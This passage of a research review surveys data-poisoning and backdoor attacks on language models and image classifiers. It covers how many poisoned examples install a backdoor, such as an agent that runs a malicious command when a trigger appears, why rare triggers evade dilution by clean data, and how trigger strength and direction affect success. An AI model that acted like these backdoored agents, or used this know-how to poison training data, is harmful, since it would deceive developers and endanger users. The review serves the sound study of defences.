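Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately for a more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, as an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. When the trigger is present, the backdoored agent also runs a malicious command. They did 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

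No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even where the poison made up nearly half the data (750 examples are 49% of the total when there are 795 clean ones). Installation became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not, and cite their results grouped by share:

| Poison share | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
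| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

Success mostly rises with the share of poisoned examples, from none of the runs to all of them. The success rate dips between 35% and 45%, but the difference between 6 of 17 and 22 of 48 runs could easily be chance. Success rises with the share partly because count and share tend to rise together in this design. With the largest clean dataset, a 25% share takes about 1,060 poisoned examples.

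The better evidence is that runs with a high share of poisoned examples but a low count failed, while others with a lower share but a higher count succeeded, so a high share is not enough. The runs are weaker evidence that adding clean data does not hinder the attack, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold and also changed the length of training. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 32, so training with 750 poisoned examples took about 97 gradient steps with the smallest clean dataset and 246 with the largest. The extra steps might help the attack and hide some of the effect of diluting the poisoned examples.

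Chance also played a large part. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, but their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The last two count as failures, though the run at 88.6% failed only narrowly. So for this one behaviour in one model, success becomes more likely between 750 and 1,000 poisoned examples, but no number in that range guarantees it.

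The share of poisoned examples clearly affected how often models ran the malicious command without the trigger. With 795 clean examples, all 11 models with an installed backdoor ran it on more than 2% of ordinary requests, and the median was 94%. With 3,181 clean examples, none of the 23 backdoored models exceeded 2%. Across all the runs, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed below this limit when the poison did not outnumber the clean data, compared with 7 of 27 when it did. A model that runs the command on 94% of ordinary requests has not learned a useful backdoor. If success also requires normal behavior without the trigger, this attack needed both enough poisoned examples and a share of no more than about half.

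### Does the count carry over to other attacks?

A smaller replication comes from *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of poison that makes a model reproduce other people's fine-tuning data. The number of poisoned examples stayed at 100 while the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, so the poison share fell from 4% to 1%. The rate of nearly verbatim copying stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% for one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% for another. However, the attack may have used more poison than it needed, which could hide the effect of some dilution. In a third model, 50 poisoned examples worked as well as 100, with rates of 8.8% and 8.4%.

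The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests an attack that poisons only the pretraining data to make an agent run a malicious command. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the models produced the command on only 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of test prompts respectively, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count.

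Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share explains these three results. The number was the same each time, and the smallest model had the highest share (0.07%), yet the attack worked least well on it. But each result comes from a single training run, and results varied widely when the same study repeated runs with different seeds. At a share of 0.1%, the results of three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

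This experiment also differs from the gibberish experiment in several ways, so it is not a failed replication. The behaviour is more complex, and the measurements came after further training on clean data, which can weaken a backdoor. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, since 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the largest model's 100 billion training tokens. 250 of them therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the 420,000 in the same number of documents used by Souly and colleagues.

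### A broad shift that followed the share

All these attacks except the one on fine-tuning data used a trigger to produce a conspicuous change in behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler change, a favourable attitude to a subject that the poisoned examples never openly mention. Their dose experiment used Catholicism as the subject and had no trigger. They fine-tuned Gemma-3, an open model from Google, on 5,000 or 10,000 short answers to everyday requests, some poisoned and some clean. They then asked it to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions and counted how often it named Catholicism.

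Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The poison share was 40% in both cases. They conclude from their mixtures that the share decides success, contrary to the earlier finding for backdoors. It is more surprising that the extra poison had no effect because the larger dataset also meant more gradient steps.

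These two results alone could also be explained if 2,000 examples were already enough for the full effect, since another 2,000 would then add nothing, whatever the share. The conclusion therefore also depends on the experiment's other mixtures, which cover only two dataset sizes, one model and one subject. The measurements are also coarse. For a success rate near 50%, a test of 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two mixtures could appear equally effective when one was moderately stronger. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs limited their significance tests to results pooled across runs.

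The same experiment shows how much the content of the poison matters, even when the number and share of poisoned examples stay the same. When every example was poisoned, 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, made the model name Catholicism more than half the time, while 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests did so less than 20% of the time.

This experiment is smaller than those suggesting that the number of poisoned examples decides success. It doubles the size of the dataset, whereas the pretraining runs covered a 22-fold range and the fine-tuning runs a hundredfold range. But the larger experiments tested only backdoors, so they do not cover the kind of behaviour tested here, and this experiment did not test backdoors.

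*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites two earlier results that also suggest the share matters. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a backdoor that works whatever the harmful request. In the other, a hidden preference almost stopped passing from one model to another when a quarter of the data came from a model without the preference.

In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share determined success by itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer in German after a trigger, using poisoned examples that contained no German. With 100,000 clean examples, the attack needed at least about 500 poisoned ones. But with 5,000 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was zero without clean data and 72% after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. The same share of poisoned examples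 could also produce a high success rate in a large dataset and no success in a small one.

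## When clean data counteracts the poison

Clean data can weaken an attack only where it trains the model to do something else with the same kind of input. This is the leading explanation for why the number of poisoned examples decides whether some attacks succeed, while their share decides others. It rests on four premises:

1. Training moves the model's predictions for each kind of input towards whatever follows such inputs in the training data.
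2. A training example therefore mostly affects predictions for inputs that resemble it.
3. A rare trigger appears in almost no clean examples, so the clean data has little effect on what the model does after the trigger.
4. A broad shift has to appear on ordinary inputs, and the clean data contains a great many of these with ordinary answers.

If all four hold, an attacker with a rare trigger needs the same number of poisoned examples regardless of the dataset's size. But an attacker who wants a broad shift needs more poisoned examples whenever the developer adds clean data.

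The idea came from online discussions. In October 2025 a commenter called SoftTalker wrote on the forum Hacker News that the near-constant number of poisoned documents found by Souly and colleagues made sense if the trigger occurred only in the attacker's documents. Another commenter argued that if people never use the trigger, nobody will set off the backdoor, but if they do use it, it will also appear in clean data. A third pointed out that an attacker could avoid both problems, since some real names are rare in training data but certain to come up in a particular application. In February 2026 a commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* extended the idea to broad shifts, suggesting that all the clean data in that study would "push back" against the planted attitude, whereas clean data without a trigger could not push back against a backdoor.

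### Separate predictions for each context

The argument is easiest to check in a model that has a separate, freely adjustable prediction for every context, meaning the text that comes before the next token. Suppose the trigger occurs k times in poisoned examples, always followed by the planted continuation, and m times in clean examples, followed by something else. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the planted continuation after the trigger. Training minimises cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what actually came next:

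L(p) = −k log p − m log(1 − p)

The derivative is −k/p + m/(1 − p), and setting it to zero gives

p = k/(k + m)

The model gives the planted continuation a probability equal to the poisoned share of the trigger's uses in the training data. With 250 poisoned uses and no clean ones, that probability is 100%. With 250 clean uses it falls to 50%, and with 25,000 it falls to about 1%. The rest of the training data does not change this probability because it affects only other predictions.

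In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called sfink asked what would happen if the poison had to compete with something already in the training data. Another commenter replied with a similar calculation, in which a single poisoned use makes up 100% of uses and adding one clean use lowers its share to 50%.

The formula also shows how an attack can change from one that depends on the count to one that depends on the share. If a fraction f of the N clean documents contain the trigger once each, then m = fN, and the clean uses increase with the dataset. This table gives the probability of the planted continuation with 250 poisoned uses:

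| How often the trigger occurs in clean data | 10 million clean documents | 1 billion clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| Once in a million documents | 96% | 20% |
| Once in 10,000 documents | 20% | 0.2% |

When an attack aims for a broad shift in the model's behavior, every clean example of the relevant kind counteracts the poison, as if each one contained the trigger. If the whole dataset is of that kind, p equals the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned.

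Some systems always output the most likely continuation, so an attack can succeed with a low-probability continuation if every alternative is even less likely. If 25,000 clean uses of a phrase continue in thousands of different ways, a planted continuation with a probability of 1% could still be the most likely. If all the clean documents give the same factual answer, the system would output that answer instead.

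### Do language models reproduce frequencies?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely small models follow the frequencies in their training data. The data contained 5,000 math problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only reproduces frequencies should split its probability evenly between the correct solution and all the possible incorrect ones.

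When the errors came from one consistent false rule, the correct solution got slightly less than half of the probability: 43.5% to 48.8% in models with 3.5 million to 86 million weights, and 46.7% to 49.3% when the correct and incorrect solutions had the same length. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in the largest of these models. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, its share fell from about 55% to 43% when the errors were chosen so that the model could learn to predict them from the problem.

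So models do not simply learn whichever answer appears most often. A plausible reason is that correct solutions to different problems support one another, because they all follow the same rules, while random errors do not. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm an explanation of this kind, but neither did. The correct solution also had some advantage over one consistent false rule, for reasons that remain unclear. The near-even split is the most relevant result for poisoning, because an attacker's examples are usually consistent. There, training on true statements gave little protection beyond what came from their number.

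### When contexts share weights

A language model uses the same weights for every context, so clean examples without the trigger can also affect how it behaves after the trigger. In a slightly richer model, the log-odds of the planted behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), are a on ordinary inputs and a + b on inputs with the trigger. Clean examples without the trigger lower a, which lowers the log-odds on both kinds of input, while poisoned examples raise both a and b.

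This model can still fit all the data, with a very low a and a very high b, but b must be higher when a is lower. Suppose that training on n clean examples in English has reduced the probability of a German answer to about 1/n, which makes a roughly −ln n. With 1,000 clean examples, a is −6.9, and with 100,000 it is −11.5. A 90% probability of a German answer corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so b has to reach 9.1 with the smaller dataset and 13.7 with the larger one. A hundred times as much clean data increases the required b by only about 50%.

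The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is consistent with this, since a hundredfold increase in clean data raised the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The model above is too crude to predict that number, but it explains how clean data without the trigger could work against a backdoor and still make little difference.

Indirect opposition should be stronger when the model has trouble separating the trigger from ordinary inputs, which depends partly on the trigger's geometry. A topic is harder to separate than a meaningless string. Draganov and colleagues tested a topic trigger by training models to express a favourable attitude to Catholicism when the topic was Ronald Reagan. They fine-tuned four models on 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. The models named Catholicism most often when the question mentioned Reagan, less often when it mentioned the United States,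 and less often still when it mentioned robotics or jazz or gave no context. Shared weights would produce this kind of gradual decline. However, the experiment used only one mixture, so it cannot show whether a topic trigger depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger for a favourable attitude to Reagan, worked much worse, and the frequency model does not explain why.

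The poison can also affect ordinary inputs, because the model processes them with the same weights as inputs containing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents often ran the malicious command without the trigger when their training included few clean examples, perhaps because there were too few to counteract this effect.

Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It failed without clean data and worked once they added some of the same kind. If clean data could only counteract the poison or have no effect on it, adding it would not have made the backdoor work.

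### Why one example is not enough

Under the formula, a single poisoned use of an otherwise unseen trigger gives the planted continuation a probability of 100%. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, however, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough. The formula assumes that training minimises the loss completely, but a model usually sees a pretraining document only once or a few times, and its weights change only slightly each time.

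Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor takes a certain number of gradient steps, which would explain part of the gap. Forgetting could explain more of it, because training on clean data between two poisoned examples changes the same weights and may undo some of the first example's effect. Another reason, given in the Hacker News reply with the 50% calculation, is that the text around the trigger and the gibberish after it differed from one poisoned document to the next. Each document supports a slightly different association, so the model needs many of them to learn what they have in common.

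One way to add this to the frequency model is to require two things of an attack. The poison count must reach some minimum K, and the relevant share must reach some minimum r. With m opposing clean examples, the attacker then needs

k ≥ max(K, mr/(1 − r))

For a rare trigger, m is close to zero, and the requirement is just K. For a broad shift in a large dataset, the second term is larger and grows in proportion to the clean data. Suppose K is 250, r is 50% and the trigger occurs once in a million clean documents. The attacker needs 250 poisoned examples until the dataset reaches 250 million documents, and then one more for every additional million. The explanation provides no way to calculate K, so the formula only combines the two patterns.

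Studies that train models on false facts suggest that K varies a great deal. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts. Its belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible facts benefited from more documents.

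The difference in plausibility suggests that pretraining data can counteract the poison. A false claim that conflicts with much of what the model learned in pretraining will be hard to plant, even if nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts it. Counting the clean examples in the fine-tuning set would not capture this effect.

### True and false answers to the same questions

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, came closest to varying the relevant share directly. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about only a small set of facts, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. Some of the text gave the correct answer and the rest gave a plausible false one. Because all the text was about these facts, the poison share and the relevant share were the same.

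When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% more than 55% of the time. These rates are lower than the share of false text partly because a quarter to a third of the answers were typically ambiguous. If 30% of answers are assumed to be ambiguous and excluded, false answers make up roughly 10%, 40% and 80–90% of the rest, which is fairly close to what the frequency model predicts. Knowledge from the original pretraining could explain why the models sometimes still gave the correct answer when all the new text was false.

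Training had a fixed length, so a higher share of poisoned examples also meant a higher count, and the experiment does not settle which of the two matters for contested facts. Two other findings do not fit the explanation well. Answers about concrete facts that are common in ordinary text shifted further than answers about specialised ones, although the original pretraining should have included more text contradicting false versions of the common facts. The models also changed their answers abruptly, after long periods with little change. The frequency model neither predicts nor rules out this pattern, because it describes only the end of training.

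### A broad shift meets opposition everywhere

In the dose experiment by Draganov and colleagues, the model had to show its planted attitude to Catholicism when asked ordinary questions. Clean examples that give ordinary answers to open-ended requests train the model to respond without that attitude. If this explanation is right, mixtures with the same share of poison should work about equally well, and the two mixtures with a 40% share did.

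In the same experiment, Draganov and colleagues filled half of a dataset with poisoned answers to open-ended requests and varied the other half. The attack had almost no effect when the other half contained clean examples, but it worked when that half contained poisoned answers to constrained questions, such as arithmetic. They concluded that even answers to constrained questions carry some of the poison.

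A commenter on their post suggested instead that the answers to constrained questions might carry no poison at all, and that the attack might work better with them only because they don't counteract the poison in the other examples. The answer to a sum, for instance, has little bearing on which religion a model names as its favourite. If so, poisoned examples made up close to 100% of the relevant data with the constrained questions and about 50% with the clean examples.

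No reply in the discussion can be traced to the researchers, but Draganov and colleagues keep the original interpretation in the October 2026 version of their paper. They write that the constrained prompts "do help", and suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects. Both interpretations could be partly right. Filling the second half with clean answers to the same constrained questions would help distinguish between them. If the attack then worked as well as it did with poisoned answers to those questions, the commenter would be right, and if it failed, the constrained answers must have carried some poison.

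### A medical attack with a tiny share

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) seems at first to be a counterexample to the claim that a broad shift depends on the share of poisoned data. Alber and colleagues mixed fabricated medical articles into The Pile, a large public training dataset, and trained models on it from scratch. The attack had no trigger. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, more than 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information when only 0.001% of its training data was false.

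But the poisoned share of the relevant text was much larger, at least in the first runs. These used models with 1.3 billion weights and targeted general medicine, neurosurgery or medications, one field at a time. The poison made up 0.5% or 1% of all the training text, based on the study's supplement, which gives an average of 5,242 or 10,484 poisoned tokens per batch of 1,048,576. TechSpot wrongly describes these figures as percentages of the relevant information, which would be a serious problem for the explanation if it were true.

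TechSpot reports that the 60 topics in the study, 20 from each field, appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. If each field accounts for a third of those documents and their length is average, the clean text on one field is about 1.5% of the data. The poison would then make up 25% to 40% of the text on that field, or 10% to 18% of the text on all 60 topics. Both estimates are rough because some topics are much more common than others and many documents that mention a topic are not really about it, which would make the poison's true share of the relevant text higher. Medication names were among the rarest terms, so poison about them probably had the least clean text to counteract it.

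The figure of 0.001% comes from a later experiment on vaccines, with a model of 4 billion weights trained on 104.7 billion tokens. It was the smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers, and it amounts to about a million tokens, or around 1,750 average-length articles. The poisoned share of the vaccine text depends on how much clean text about vaccines the model also saw. If clean vaccine text made up 0.01% of the data, the poisoned share was about 9%, and if it made up 0.1%, the share was about 1%. The 0.1% figure seems more likely, because much of The Pile comes from collections of medical papers.

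If the poison made up only 1% of the relevant text, a large change in the answers would be hard to explain, but the change may have been small. An unpoisoned model would also have given some of the incorrect answers, so the poison caused fewer of them than the 7% suggests. Also, most medical papers that mention vaccines do not discuss whether they are dangerous, while many of the test prompts were the beginnings of sentences about risks or side effects. The poison may have made up much more than 1% of the text that continues such sentences.

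This last argument could make the explanation too easy to defend, because narrowing what counts as the same kind of input can make almost any relevant share look large enough. The vaccine experiment is therefore compatible with the explanation but provides little support for it.

Models poisoned in one field also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the attack had not targeted. This could not happen if a model learned its prediction for each context separately, without shared weights. Fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce the harmful output of a model trained with 0.1% poison, but that model had seen around 100 million poisoned tokens, so the fine-tuning set was small by comparison.

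Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, assuming the required share of poisoned data stays constant. If success depended on the number of poisoned articles instead, about 1,750 would be enough for that model too. Under the frequency model, the larger number is more likely, because a larger dataset would normally contain more clean text about vaccines.

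### Results that would refute the explanation

The most direct test of whether clean documents containing the trigger weaken the attack would keep the poisoned examples and the total amount of clean data fixed, and vary only how many clean documents contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, but their trigger was rare in all of it. If clean documents with the trigger do counteract the poison, 250 poisoned documents should become much less effective as the number of those clean documents rises from zero to 25,000.

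Such a test would have to put the clean uses of the trigger in the same kind of documents as the poisoned ones. If the trigger appeared in, say, forum posts in the poisoned data and news articles in the clean data, the model could learn to respond to the trigger only in forum posts, and the clean uses would not counteract the backdoor.

The refusal experiment by Souly and colleagues, which matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned examples, could be adapted to test indirect opposition in a similar way. A new version could keep the poison at 100 examples and raise the refusals from 100 to 10,000. If the trigger is easy to separate from the rest of a request, the extra refusals should make little difference. A large fall in the attack success rate would mean that clean data without the trigger can strongly oppose a backdoor, and that the trigger's rarity in clean data does not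 protect the attack.

If the explanation is right, unrelated clean data, such as computer code, should dilute the poison much less than open-ended answers do when the attack aims for a broad shift. If both kinds weakened the attack equally, its success would depend on the poison's share of all the training data. Researchers would have to decide which data is relevant before seeing the results. They could do this by briefly training a copy of the model on each kind of clean data alone and measuring how far the probability of the planted behaviour falls.

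## How the trigger's strength and direction affect success

Counting how often a trigger occurs in clean data treats it as either present or absent. But some triggers also stand out from ordinary inputs more than others, and theorists describe this with geometry. They represent an input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and therefore as a point in a space with many dimensions. Adding the trigger moves the point:

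x → x + av

Here x is the original input, v is the direction in which the attacker moves it, and a is the trigger strength, or how far it moves. The attacker also changes the example's label to the one they want the model to give when the trigger is present. A faint patch and a bright patch in the same corner of a photograph have the same direction but different strengths, while a patch in another corner has a different direction. In the linear example of Manoj and Blum's theory, the attacker changed x₂ from 0 to 1, so v pointed along x₂ and a was 1.

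### Overlap with clean data

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived limits on the errors of a model trained on such data. Their attacker picks each training example with probability ε, moves it by av and relabels it. If error means the average gap between the probability the model predicts and the true one, the upper bounds are

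error on clean inputs ≤ (R + cT)/(1 − ε)

error on inputs with the trigger ≤ (R + cT)/ε

R is the model's error on new data from the same poisoned mixture, and it normally shrinks as the training set grows. T is the probability that a clean input lies at least a/4 away from the average of its class, measured along v, and c is a constant. (If the trigger points from one class towards the other, it also has to be long compared with the distance between them.)

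Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along v, the poison share ε is 1%, and c is 1. With a strength of 8, T is 4.6%, and dividing it by ε gives 460%, so the bound is useless. With a strength of 16, T is 0.006%, and the same division adds 0.6% to the bound on the error for inputs with the trigger.

As the training set grows, R goes to zero, but the lower bounds show that both errors stay above a multiple of the density of clean data at about the trigger's distance from the class average. These errors remain because clean and poisoned examples overlap, giving conflicting labels to the same kind of input.

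Wang, Xian and colleagues conclude that the poison share, the trigger's strength and direction, and the shape of the clean data determine whether an attack succeeds. A larger share helps the attack on inputs with the trigger and hurts it on clean ones. The theory is of little use for very small shares, however, because it divides R by the share. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the share was 0.00016%, so this division multiplies R by more than 600,000. Wang, Xian and colleagues leave open when an attack with a vanishing share succeeds, but conjecture that it depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm.

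For a given strength, the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data thin out fastest. If the data are normally distributed, this is the direction in which they vary least, and the trigger's strength must be at least of order √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to a million raises this minimum by only 22%. The minimum applies when success means that both errors shrink as fast as those of a model trained on clean data. An attacker who accepts a fixed error of 1% would not need a stronger trigger as the data grew.

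If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a shift of any size along it is enough for the attack to succeed. Wang, Xian and colleagues use this to explain triggers that people cannot see. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so a tiny change can move an image to where no clean photograph lies. But the theorem describes what happens as the training set grows without limit. A smaller shift may take more data to learn, because the model must change its answer over a shorter distance.

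Their image experiments support the claim about strength. With 5% poison, when they raised the brightness of a small patch from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, the share of triggered photographs that the model put in the attacker's class rose from 51% to 99%, and accuracy on clean photographs rose from 82% to 93%. The evidence on direction is less clear. In a simulation with two classes, the trigger worked best along the direction of least variation, which was also perpendicular to the line between the classes, so either property could explain the result.

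For generative models, which produce outputs rather than labels, Wang, Xian and colleagues prove that a trigger can succeed at any strength if it shifts inputs in a direction in which clean inputs don't vary. They give no minimum strength for inputs that vary in every direction. They present the theory as applying to large language models, but their only text experiment used a small translation model. A single trigger word made the model produce a chosen word more than 96% of the time, while a standard score of translation quality fell by 0.3%. This result fits the theorem, but the experiment used only one trigger, so it could not test how strength or direction affects success.

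### When a stronger trigger backfires

The trigger in training doesn't have to be as strong as the one the attacker uses later. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera with a sticker on a road sign can only use a small sticker, but can put any trigger in the training data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* by fixing the test trigger and varying the training trigger.

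In the model, the clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label. The attacker takes examples from the negative class, moves them by av and labels them positive. The learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the positive label if the total is above zero. Training also penalises large weights. The number of dimensions p and the number of examples n grow together, with p/n approaching a fixed ratio κ. If p stayed fixed while n grew, as in classical statistics, random errors in the weights would average out. Because p grows too, some of that error remains.

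The attack depends on h, the weight that the classifier learns along v. If the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and training minimises squared error, then to a close approximation

h(a) = Aa/(B + Ca²)

A, B and C are positive and do not depend on a. For weak triggers, h grows almost in proportion to a, because the Ca² term is small. For strong ones it falls roughly as A/(Ca). The slope is A(B − Ca²)/(B + Ca²)², which is zero at a = √(B/C), so this is where h peaks. With A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.04, the peak is at 5:

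| Training strength a | Learned weight h(a) | Score added by a test trigger of strength 0.5 | Score added by a test trigger as strong as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 23.5 |

(These values make the arithmetic easy. In the actual model, A is never more than twice C.)

The weight falls because a stronger training trigger takes less weight to raise the score by the same amount. If the training trigger moves an input by 20 units, a weight of 0.05 is enough to raise the score by 1. With that weight, a test trigger of strength 0.5 raises the score by only 0.025. Flynn and colleagues prove that h also peaks and then falls for other common training losses, including the logistic loss, which is closer to what language models use. Once the classifier labels the strongly shifted examples correctly by a wide margin, they hardly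 affect training.

This also removes an apparent conflict with Wang, Xian and colleagues, who found that stronger triggers work better. They used the same trigger in training and testing, as in the last column of the table, where the added score keeps rising. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) also assumes that the trigger is the same in training and testing, but uses a simpler model in which the clean data vary equally in all directions. With almost no penalty on large weights, the average score of a triggered input depends only on a²ε, so halving the strength a would take four times the poison share ε to make up for it.

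When the test trigger is fixed, adding poison has a less predictable effect. A and C are both roughly proportional to the poison share when it is small. Quadrupling the share in the example gives A = 4 and C = 0.16, which halves the best strength to 2.5 and doubles the weight at the peak to 5. At a strength of 20, the weight rises only from 1.18 to 1.23, and Flynn and colleagues show that with a strong enough trigger, adding poison reduces the weight. These results apply to a classifier that reweights fixed features. The tradeoff between strength and share may differ in a network that learns its own features.

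Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the trigger used in training. When the trigger is weak, poisoned examples look like ordinary negative examples with the wrong label, so they reduce the weight the classifier puts on the real difference between the classes. When the trigger is strong, the classifier can fit their labels using the trigger direction v and leave the rest of its weights almost unchanged.

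The poison shrinks the weight on the real difference but not the noise that comes from having too few examples per dimension, so it lowers the ratio of signal to noise. Without this noise, the smaller weight would not matter, because scaling all the weights down equally changes no predictions. In Flynn and colleagues' calculation for real photographs, the noise made up about 20% of the variance in the scores. With unlimited data for each dimension, the noise would disappear, and strong triggers would bring no gain in clean accuracy.

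Triggers are most damaging along the direction in which the clean data vary least. If the clean data vary a lot along the trigger's direction, any weight on that direction adds random variation to the scores of clean inputs, so training keeps the weight small. When the data hardly vary in that direction, the weight adds almost no variation to those scores. Flynn and colleagues agree with Wang, Xian and colleagues about the best direction, but in Flynn and colleagues' model an arbitrarily weak trigger does not work. A tiny shift would need a huge weight to change the label, and the penalty on large weights prevents such a weight even where clean data do not vary at all.

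Flynn and colleagues checked the theory on about 9,600 photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, so κ was about 0.32. They fixed the poison share at 5% and the test strength at 0.5, and varied the training strength from 0 to 1.5. As the training strength increased, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss became more accurate on clean data, while attack success peaked and then fell, much as the theory predicts. Artificial data with the same averages and variances gave similar curves, which suggests the finer structure of the photographs had little effect.

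They then trained ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, 25 times at each setting. The same three patterns appeared, although the proofs do not cover such networks. These results support the theory's qualitative predictions for one pair of image classes, but they do not show that the formula for h gives the right peak for a deep network.

### Sparsely populated regions

Variance is a crude measure of where clean data lie. Data might form two tight clusters far apart, with a wide empty gap between them, and so have a high variance in a direction where a trigger could easily reach an empty region. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, use density instead. Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs at x and q(x) that of inputs with the trigger. If clean inputs at x never have the attacker's label, an ideal classifier trained on the mixture gives that label a probability of

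εq(x)/((1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x))

This is the relevant share at the point x, so the formula extends the frequency model from separate contexts to a continuous space. With a poison share of 1%, the probability is 1% where clean and triggered inputs are equally dense, 50% where clean inputs are 100 times sparser than triggered ones, and 99% where they are 10,000 times sparser.

Wang, Li and Wong show that placing triggered inputs where clean ones are rare helps the attacker in two ways. There is little clean data to outweigh the poison, and the poison changes the model's answers to few clean inputs. The trigger's strength matters only because it affects where the input falls. Success does not peak at a particular strength, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the poisoned training inputs.

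Like the frequency model, this account assumes that the classifier has learned the exact probabilities, so it cannot explain why an attack needs a minimum number of examples. Wang, Li and Wong tested attacks based on this idea on four image datasets but not on text.

### Strength and direction in text

An attacker cannot increase a word's strength by a chosen amount, such as 30%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists triggers made of rare tokens, inserted sentences, altered characters, writing styles and sentence structures. A writing style changes different words in every sentence, so no single vector v describes it. Even a fixed word can move the model's internal state differently in different sentences, because the model converts each token into a list of numbers and then repeatedly combines it with those of the surrounding tokens.

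Density carries over more easily. A sequence of tokens that never appears in clean text has a clean density of zero, even if every token in it is common. But a model may respond to only part of the sequence, and that part may not be rare. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA, reports that two triggers worked and a third never did. The model read DNA in chunks of six letters, and the failed trigger ended in the third most common chunk in the training data. Even when a whole trigger is very rare, a common last chunk has many other continuations in clean data that counteract the planted one. With only three triggers, though, some other difference between them could explain the result.

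Text experiments have come closest to varying a trigger's direction and strength by varying its rarity and length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained three small models to summarise computer code. They changed one word of an otherwise fixed trigger, trying 96 words that each occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the training examples. Rarer words worked better, but the correlations between frequency and success were only −0.11, −0.22 and −0.40, and the weakest could be due to chance. Words that never occurred in the clean data did better than average in 17 of 18 runs.

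Longer triggers also worked better. With five poisoned examples among 10,000, the mean success rate in one model was 2.4% for triggers with one to five added words and 29.6% for those with six to ten. The researchers chose words that were about equally common, so rarity does not explain the difference. However, they always took the words in the same order from one list of ten, so a single effective word could have helped all the longer triggers. Fixed triggers outperformed ones that varied from example to example, which is consistent with theories that assume a constant shift.

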